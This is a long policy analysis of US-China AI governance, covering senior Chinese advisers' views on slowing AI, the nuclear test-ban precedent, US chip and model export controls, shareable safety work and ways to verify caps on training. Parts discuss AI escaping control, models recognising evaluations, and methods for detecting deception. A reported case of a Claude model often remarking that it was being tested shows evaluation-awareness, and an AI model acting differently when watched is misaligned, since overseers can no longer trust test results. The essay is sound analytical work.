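At a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 2 December, two weeks after the article, several of China's most senior AI advisers publicly explained why they opposed a slowdown. Amodei had just published his second essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also published an essay, in which he said that slowing internal development had hurt his company competitively.

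Gao Wen, who also sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the forum that "development is paramount". Kanchwala, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Gao did not want regulators to hold back progress because of any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a national institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should determine the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He also wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

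Gao has not abandoned his earlier warning. His 2021 paper called for countermeasures against AI that keeps improving itself, and the limits he proposed in Hong Kong would be one such countermeasure. Amodei is worried about much the same systems, and he would make companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. Gao would not slow the industry, but he would ban a particular kind of machine.

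Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, cautioned that even a leading developer might be unable to predict when its own model would break through such limits, according to Kanchwala. If Xue is right, regulators would need good tests, and enough time to run them before each release, to enforce Gao's rule before a system had rewritten its goals. Time for testing is a large part of what Amodei is asking for. The panellists also agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

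Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. The comparison supports more restraint than he seemed to want. Regulators must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, however long that takes, and they ground aircraft that turn out to be dangerous. In March 2019, China's aviation authority became the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. An AI regulator with the same powers could keep a model out of use for years.

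These advisers accept that AI could escape control, but they think the danger comes from certain designs and poor supervision, and they treat the speed of development as a separate matter. More warnings about extinction are unlikely to change their minds, because they have already heard such warnings, and Gao has written one. They might be persuaded if researchers could show that a proper test for deception takes six months while companies release a stronger model every three. The advisers would then find it hard to defend both trustworthy systems and an unrestricted pace.

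Some Chinese experts go further than Gao. Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed. "We must never forget our responsibility" to control AI, he said, in a speech reported by the Chinese news site Guancha. But the advisers who keep their access are more likely to be those who accept rapid development, and visitors to the Hong Kong forum mostly heard from them. Xinhua's report on that forum did not mention the argument over pace.

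It is also unclear whether the advisers shaped policy or followed it. A month before Gong asked for mandatory incident reporting, an NDRC official had said that developers should disclose accidents and vulnerabilities. Gong may have suggested this to officials long before, or he may have been supporting a decision they had already made. Either way, he could be useful now because he wants China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report. The incident channel cannot work without such an agreement, and Kanchwala notes that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, do not seem to have met about the channel in Shenzhen.

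### The nuclear scientists

China's shift on nuclear test bans is an encouraging precedent for people who hope that scientists can persuade Beijing to accept limits. In 1963 China denounced the first nuclear test ban treaty as a fraud. But in September 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids all nuclear explosions, on the day the treaty opened for signature. In the years before China signed, its weapons scientists had begun to meet foreign experts on arms control.

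A group of Chinese scientists started regular talks with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences in 1988. Foreign physicists also taught seminars on arms control in Beijing. The institute that did the calculations for China's nuclear weapons created its own arms control programme, so warhead designers and arms control specialists worked in the same building. One of the younger specialists, Li Bin, did research at American universities and then advised the Chinese team at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty negotiations in 1996.

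In *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined whether these contacts changed China's policy. He uses "learning" to mean that leaders change their beliefs about what makes a country secure, for instance by concluding that an arms race leaves everyone less safe. "Adaptation" means that they keep their old beliefs but change tactics because circumstances have changed. Either can lead a country to sign the same treaty, so one has to look at other behaviour to tell them apart. Leaders who have learned should accept limits that require them to give something up, while those who have adapted should join agreements that constrain others and resist those that constrain them.

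Johnston found mostly adaptation. Some of the specialists had taken up new ideas about security, but he saw little sign that these had replaced the leadership's older view of the world. China signed the CTBT eight months after his article came out, which is hard to explain by adaptation alone because the treaty required sacrifices. China agreed to stop testing after 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, while its designers were still working on smaller warheads. During the negotiations it also dropped its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions and accepted that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council could approve an inspection on its territory.

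In *Social States* (2008), Johnston argued that China's leaders cared about their country's reputation and did not want to be blamed for wrecking a treaty that most of the world supported. As before, he did not think that foreign experts had persuaded them that a ban was good for China.

Others have weighed the same events differently. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Bates Gill and Evan Medeiros, 2000) emphasised that foreign pressure worked alongside a growing community of experts inside China. Jeffrey Lewis argued in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007) that Chinese leaders had long believed a small force capable of striking back was enough. On that view, the ban required them to give up less than it seemed to, and they had little to learn.

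The nuclear case resembles AI in several respects. Zhou Bowen's laboratory builds models and also studies how to keep them safe, much as the weapons institute did with warheads. Unofficial meetings gave the nuclear scientists technical knowledge and a shared vocabulary, and diplomats needed both when serious negotiations began. But the scientists had been in contact for eight years when China signed the test ban, and the AI dialogues began only in 2023. Chinese leaders have so far adopted the language of AI safety in resolutions, speeches and frameworks, where it commits them to little, and have not accepted a limit on how capable a model may be. By Johnston's test, that looks like adaptation.

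The largest difference between the nuclear test ban and AI is the pressure from outside China. In 1996 the United States wanted the ban and had already stopped testing, and the treaty was nearly finished, so China would have stood out if it had refused to sign. Nobody has offered Beijing an AI treaty, and Trump opposes slowing down, so China's reputation doesn't suffer if it continues developing AI. If Johnston is right about why China signed, the pressure that mattered most in 1996 is missing today, and Chinese scientists cannot create it by themselves.

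AI development also has no obvious point at which a country has done enough. Weapons designers could tell their leaders that the warheads worked and that further tests would add little, whereas an AI company always has a better model to build and customers who will pay for it. The test ban is also only a partial success, since China has never ratified the treaty, the US Senate voted it down in 1999, and it has not entered into force.

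In 1986 two of China's leading nuclear weapons designers, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, saw that the United States and the Soviet Union had tested so much that they would soon no longer need to. They advised the leadership to speed up China's own tests before a ban arrived. The leadership agreed, and China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996, the day before it began a moratorium. Deng and Yu had used their strong understanding of arms control to help China finish its programme in time. This should worry anyone who wants Chinese scientists to prepare their government for limits on AI. If those scientists came to believe that a cap on training was two years away, some might advise Beijing to train as much as it could before then.

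## Do controls on chips and models prevent cooperation?

A cap on training would add to the limits that Chinese scientists already face. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the AI chips that China can buy, and it has since extended its controls to rented computers and, in one case, to particular AI models. People who want the two countries to cooperate on safety disagree about whether these controls help or get in the way.

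Both governments treat frontier AI as a source of military and economic power. People can use a model that finds software flaws to protect a bank or to break into one. Few factories can make the chips, but a thief can copy a trained model in full, and an engineer can reveal a training method in conversation.

Controls on chips and models make ordinary technical contact awkward. If a Chinese tester asks an American colleague how she got a model to show its most dangerous abilities, her answer would help him find risks, but it might also help his company get better performance from its own model. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export, so two people in the same office may need a licence to work together.

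### Controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, released the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. Nvidia, the main supplier, then designed slower chips that stayed under the limits. A year later, BIS extended the controls to most of these chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It revised the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

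In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced it.

Trump has both loosened and tightened the controls. In November 2025, after he and Xi agreed on a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped refusing licences by default for certain chips bound for China and began reviewing applications case by case. The change covered Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and other chips of equal or lower performance.

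The licence conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. Buyers must also stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Even with a licence, a sale requires a Chinese company willing to depend on a supplier whose government may change its mind.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict this. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American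 arms embargo.

BIS calculates this figure by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same estimate. If each chip completed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, less than a tenth of what 10,000 chips would. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips to train a modest model, but not a frontier model.

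BIS counts linked data centres together, but a company could perhaps rent just under the limit from each of several unlinked ones. That would work for answering customers' questions. It would work badly for a single training run, because the chips constantly exchange results.

The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts serving a restricted customer on that scale needs American authorisation. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

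BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks people there may pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for recipients with American headquarters, subject to reporting. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved. The rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

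### Controls on models

Five months earlier, the US government had used export controls to restrict access to models directly. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

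Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. It called the order a misunderstanding and was trying to restore access. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

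The order's terms would have excluded British testers as well as Chinese ones, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Any joint testing with Chinese scientists would need protection from an order like this, which took effect the day it arrived.

Chinese companies can also benefit from American models through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers, without access to its parameters. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

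On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

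China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless and that companies everywhere use distillation, including American companies that learn from Chinese models. It promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. But in the same statement it said China was willing to hold government talks on AI as an equal, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

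Bessent also said that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, but this is true only of a company that does no research of its own. If the American agencies are right about how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, Chinese progress should slow noticeably once American companies block the accounts used for it. If it does not, the Commerce Ministry's claim that distillation is just an ordinary tool will be more plausible.

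### How far behind China is

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped prepare *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. The estimate comes from common benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. If a closed model reaches a certain score in January and the first open-weight model matches it in July, the gap is six months. The range is wide because open-weight models are further behind in some abilities than in others.

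This is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Chinese companies make many, but not all, of the best open-weight models. American companies keep some of their strongest models private, which hides part of their lead. Distilled models may also do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

Chip controls could matter a great deal even if the gap in test scores between American and Chinese models stayed small. A Chinese company might match an American model six months later and still have far too few chips to serve as many customers, or to run thousands of copies as automated researchers.

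### The case for keeping the controls

Supporters say that controls gain time, which could help others besides American companies. The Singapore Consensus reports that scientists broadly expect hacking ability like that of Anthropic's Mythos to spread within months, in some cases through open models with weak safeguards. If chip controls delayed such a model by half a year, hospitals and banks, including those in China, would have half a year longer to repair their software.

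A secure lead also makes it safer for the United States to propose mutual restraint. Suppose both countries agree to slow down, and China could gain three months by cheating before anyone noticed. The United States could take that risk with a nine-month lead but not with a two-month lead. This differs from Amodei's argument that a lead would let the United States slow down whether or not China agrees.

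The controls also give the United States bargaining power, since Chinese companies want chips and Washington can offer them. But the Trump administration has loosened controls twice without getting anything for safety in return. It suspended the affiliates rule as part of a truce in which China suspended limits on its exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. The January conditions for H200 sales are meant to protect supplies for American customers and keep the chips from prohibited users, but they don't cover how a buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities.

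### The case against them

Critics reply that the controls make every American safety proposal look like an attempt to contain China. China's Commerce Ministry linked the distillation accusation to an American monopoly on computing power, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. The American side has made it easier to see its safety proposals this way. Bessent's Treasury helped write the November chip rule, and Bessent has done most of the public talking about the AI dialogue. National Law Review describes the rule as covering "Super Intelligence semiconductors", and "Super Intelligence" is the term Washington wanted both countries to use in their safety talks.

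Sanctions could also affect companies that have taken part in safety work. The agencies' advisory named Zhipu and StepFun among the companies engaged in distillation, and leaders of both have signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. If the US government sanctioned them over distillation, their lawyers might well tell staff to avoid American researchers altogether.

The other worry is that controls push China to make its own chips. A Chinese company that cannot count on American chips has a reason to buy worse ones at home, and its money helps the domestic maker improve. Once China can make enough good chips, the United States can no longer offer American chips in return for restraint. Outsiders would also find it harder to track Chinese computing power through chip sales.

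China might want its own chips even without the controls, since no large country likes to depend on a rival for something so important. The dispute is therefore about how much the controls speed up China's efforts to make them, and whether the delay the controls cause in the meantime is worth it.

### What the record shows

If controls prevented all cooperation, agreements should be rare just after Washington tightens them.

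| American action | Nearest step between the governments |
|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter limits on chips | Three weeks later, Xi and Biden agree to hold talks on AI |
| December 2024: further controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Less than three weeks earlier, they affirm human control of nuclear weapons |
| January 2026: case-by-case review of H200 sales | Four months later, the governments agree to hold talks on AI |
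| 8 September 2026: accusation of distillation and threat of sanctions | Later that month, Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 16 November 2026: rule on overseas data centres | Three days later, they meet in Shenzhen, and Trump announces "joint guardrails" |

Three of these steps came within weeks of a new restriction or accusation, so controls clearly do not rule out narrow agreements. But none of them limited what either country could build, so they are much weaker evidence about whether China would accept a cap on training while the United States restricted its access to chips.

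Scientists have kept working together too. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but also from Alibaba, ByteDance and from Huawei, which has been under American trade restrictions since 2019. In November 2026 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax contributed, but none of the leading American developers did. This may be because the World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and an American company might be more comfortable at a meeting organised by Singapore.

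Loosening controls could provide better evidence. If suspicion about containment is the main obstacle, Beijing should accept more cooperation after Washington relaxes a rule than it did before. The January change is a poor test because Anthropic's Mythos also alarmed both governments before they agreed to talk in May. For a cleaner test, Washington could offer to exchange something specific, such as tests for whether models can deceive their operators, and promise not to link the exchange to chips in either direction. If Beijing refused and gave the chip controls as its reason, that would support the critics.

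Chinese orders for H200s would also be informative. If companies chose weaker domestic chips even when both governments allowed the sale, China's push to make its own chips would no longer depend much on the controls, and relaxing them would achieve little. Researchers could test the supporters' view by checking whether American companies spend more time on safety when their lead grows.

Joint research papers are another measure of cooperation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and remained so. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their count ends just as the chip controls begin. A complete count to 2026 would show whether joint work fell afterwards, although travel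 rules and investigations of Chinese-born scientists could also have reduced it.

For now, the controls look like a serious obstacle to a cap on training but only a minor one to exchanging safety methods. Researchers still have to choose carefully what they share because of them.

### What rivals can share

Governments have shared safety technology with rivals before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them.

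Bucknall and colleagues suggest checking for four risks before sharing AI safety work with a rival. Sharing the work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival in particular catch up. It might reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid. And the rival might use the contact to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

**Verification methods** pose little of the first two risks, because confirming how much compute a training run used does not make the resulting model any better. The other two risks are more serious. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and a country that helped to design a checking tool could build in a way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

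They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Each country knew in advance how much the others could see, and AI inspections could set similar limits. But openness also carries risks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published work on verification could show evaders what to avoid or help someone misuse the methods.

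**Protocols** are written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a list of test results that should stop a release. They are probably the safest thing to share, because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main risk is political, since governments and companies often push for international standards that favour their own products.

Countries also badly need protocols for handling AI incidents. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that only six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and only seven for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. American and Chinese teams could draft a shared incident form without giving each other access to their models.

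**Tests** are riskier. Testers have to draw out a model's full ability to find the worst it can do, and the same techniques can make the model more useful. Just telling earlier models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A demanding test of weapons knowledge also contains sensitive information, and a developer who wanted a dangerous model could use the scores to measure progress.

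The two sides can share the software that runs a test without sharing the dangerous questions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses Britain's Inspect software in this way. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese laboratories know about tests for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted them systematically, so shared tools could help them do so.

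Both countries also need tests that a model cannot recognise. The Singapore Consensus describes an evaluation in which outside testers could not rely on the results because a Claude model so often remarked that it was being tested. A Chinese developer with the same problem could release a dangerous model by mistake, which would hurt Americans too. General methods for hiding the signs of a test would be worth sharing, but the tests themselves should stay secret so developers cannot train models to pass them.

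**Research on model internals** is an attempt to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, for example whether it has noticed a test or is hiding something. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess this area, but applying their four checks to it gives a mixed result. Researchers in both countries can study the same open-weight model, often a Chinese one, without sharing secrets. To study a closed model, they would need very deep access or its parameters, and a company that shared the parameters with a rival would be giving away the model itself.

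The findings can also be misused. A researcher who finds the internal pattern that makes a model refuse dangerous requests may be able to disable that pattern, and someone who learns which parts of a model contribute little to its performance could build a cheaper model. It seems reasonable to publish methods for detecting deception in open-weight models but withhold details of how to remove safeguards or train models more efficiently.

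**Shared computers** for safety research would fall directly under the chip controls. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international research cluster on which scientists from several countries could study large models. The same chips could also train models for weapons or commercial competition. If a cluster outside China let a Chinese company use more than about 750 H100s, the cluster's suppliers would now need a US licence, even if everyone involved was working on safety.

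## Could limits on AI be verified and enforced?

Before either government accepts a cap on AI training, it will want to know whether it could tell if the other broke it. Inspectors can look for the chips, electricity and buildings that the largest training runs need, although they can't inspect ideas or count the copies of a file.

### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. With cooling, 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, think a data centre of that size is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

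Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory the chips use. Inspectors could therefore track most new chips from the few factories that make them. They would also need access to Chinese factories, because China has begun to build its own supply chain.

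In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that inspectors should count computing rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little physical space. They break the inspectors' job into four questions.

1. Did the owner describe the declared work truthfully?
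2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared chips do anything else?
4. Does the country have large groups of chips that it has not declared?

If inspectors cannot answer even one of the four questions, someone could cheat without being caught. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, which they call layers, for answering these questions. Each layer, in its full form, could answer all four, so inspectors who used several would still have some protection if one failed.

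### Checking from inside the chips

The chips could keep records of their own work. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could sign a certificate showing that a model came from particular code and data. Confidential computing lets a tester run an agreed test program on an encrypted model and receive only the result, so the owner can keep the model secret. This layer of verification would show inspectors more of what the chips do than any other.

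Verification then depends on the security of the chip, and chips have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Beijing would also have to trust American-designed chips, and Washington would have to trust Huawei's. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

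Limited verification tools already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could hack current chips, and they think robust tools will take a major effort to develop.

A chip that records its own work doesn't help if inspectors never see the chip. Manufacturers could add a lock that slows the chip down unless it regularly receives approval, which would soon make a hidden data centre useless. A rival could abuse such a lock, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses it.

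### Checking from outside the chips

Inspectors who do not trust the chips could attach their own devices. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and the inspectors compare it with what the declared job should produce. Engineers could fit some kinds of tap to existing equipment, but a tap at the edge of a server rack misses data that stays inside the rack, and tapping every link would mean redesigning hardware that companies keep secret. Inspectors can learn little from encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

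The traffic can include parts of the model itself, so a badly designed tap would be very useful for spying. Both countries would have to agree on a simple public design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and limit how much data the rest could send out.

This work is at an early stage. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on a related design, in which a guarded processor beside each AI chip checks what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

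Sensors that measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals expose much less, because their readings don't contain the model. If a company declared 80 days of work in a 100-day period but the meters showed its chips running hard throughout, it would have to explain the other 20 days. Inspectors would also need to check that the declared work was real, which they could do by re-running randomly chosen stretches of the training and checking that the results roughly matched.

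The re-running puts secrets at risk because inspectors need the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting country would supply and run the machines, while the owner's guards would control what left the building. An AI system might eventually do the auditing and report only its verdict, and the two governments could then wipe its memory. They would first have to agree on an AI that both trusted.

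Measurements always leave a margin for cheating. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the work in a centre with 10,000 chips, the missing 5 per cent equals the work of 500 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 500 chips could do 10²⁴ operations in about 58 days, which is the most the draft agreement would allow for a whole training run. A smaller margin might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Researchers also have to solve several problems before they can rely on the method. For example, a company might invent results that pass a partial re-run without doing the original work.

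### Asking people, and spying on them

Most of this hardware is years away, but governments could soon start talking to employees. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. These counts probably leave out many builders, suppliers and maintenance staff who would also notice a secret project.

In a whistleblower programme, inspectors could meet employees regularly, show them some of their employer's declarations and ask in private whether they were true. The programme could offer anonymity and rewards, and limit what employees may disclose to protect trade secrets. It would miss a small, loyal group that the security services had vetted and were watching. It would become less useful as AI took over more of the work, because fewer people would know what a company was doing.

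Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody wants to report one. Inspectors ask several employees the same questions and look for contradictions. Governments have long experience with interviews, but people can rehearse their answers, and nobody knows how often inspectors would detect this. An agreed list of questions would protect most secrets, although an engineer could still accidentally reveal a training method. Under the draft agreement, officials from the interviewee's own country may supervise the interview. This would also protect secrets, but a frightened interviewee would say less in front of them.

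National intelligence agencies, which both countries already have, can monitor without permission, using satellites, intercepted messages, informants and hacking. It is hard to say how much they would miss, and other countries could not easily check their findings. Intelligence work also exposes more secrets than other verification methods, because spies collect information beyond what a treaty entitles them to. A government that publishes its findings may also reveal how it got them.

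The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on American and Chinese intelligence in the same way, so each country would be the main source of accusations against the other.

Using both people and devices to verify limits on AI makes cheating harder, because a state that wanted to fool the sensors would need people to tamper with them, and any of those people might reveal it.

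### Inspectors and the count of chips

Scher and Thiergart examined many of the same methods and found that most needed years of research. They were still hopeful, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to check that nobody moves them.

A server might later be able to check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so one that arrives within five milliseconds must come from less than 750 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so the method needs chips that are much harder to tamper with.

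Scher and Thiergart would track chips first and data centres second. Developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so a search for a single very large data centre could miss a large project.

They also suggest limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate with each other. A group of 128, for instance, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. That link could still carry a chatbot's answers, which take up a few kilobytes each. But in ordinary training across sites, the groups would have to exchange updates for the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one update could take up 200 gigabytes. Over a link of one gigabit a second, each exchange would take about 27 minutes, and 10,000 exchanges would take about six months. Engineers can add such a limit with fairly small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have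 to read any code. The limit is less secure than these figures make it look, because researchers keep finding ways to compress the updates and exchange them less often.

Trade policy partly determines how many countries inspectors have to cover. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer governments have to take part if export controls concentrate the chips in a few countries. If the controls worked well enough, most of the chips that needed monitoring would be in the United States, and so would most of the inspectors. China would learn a great deal about American laboratories while giving inspectors little access to its own. The Chinese government could therefore find such a treaty attractive, but persuading the American government to accept it could be nearly impossible.

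Scher and Thiergart accept that the United States could control frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while, if it kept its lead and protected its models from theft. It might then not want a treaty at all, and Chinese leaders would have to trust American regulators to prevent a disaster that could also hit China.

### The draft agreement's limits

The draft agreement requires owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also sets three limits on the size of a training run. The table shows how quickly two groups of chips would reach them, again assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

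| Rule | Limit in FLOP | 16 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above this needs approval | 10²² | 18 days | 7 hours |
| Further training of an existing model above this is illegal | 10²³ | 6 months | 3 days |
| Any training run above this is illegal | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 chips: 7.3 days to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume the chips use less precise numbers, which makes the chips faster. A skilled cheat would therefore need less than half the time in the table.

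The ban on larger runs is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. A Chinese company that rented 750 chips abroad, roughly the most it can now rent without an American licence, would reach the limit in about 39 days. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. They would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but inspectors can measure the amount of computing.

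The limit on further training looks like the weakest of the three. Someone could download an open-weight model and train it on 16 chips for six months, or about ten weeks on the faster assumption, before reaching the banned level. They would break the rules long before then if they didn't get approval to go above 10²² FLOP. But a cluster that small would not have to be declared, so inspectors might never find out about it.

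Baker and colleagues designed the six layers for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand chips running for 90 days do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times what the draft agreement permits. Even a good version of the six layers could therefore miss a smaller run that still clearly broke the agreement. Baker and colleagues think only the chips' own records and network taps might work for much smaller projects.

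### How a fixed limit weakens

If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10²³, in two years. Sixteen chips could then train it in under seven months instead of five years. After four years, they would need about three weeks.

The unchanged limit would no longer prevent what its designers wanted it to prevent. To keep the same ability as far out of reach as before, the parties would have to cut the training limit to a ninth within two years. They would also have to lower the maximum size of an undeclared cluster from 16 chips to about two, which fit inside one desktop computer. Inspectors who now need to visit data centres would have to search offices, universities and eventually homes.

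These figures could easily be wrong. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which Scher and colleagues cite for their estimate, found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, but the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen. After two years of progress, 16 chips would still need about 18 months at the slowest of these rates and about two months at the fastest. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven on its own.

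Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a country to make a bomb, and research will not reduce that amount by two-thirds every year.

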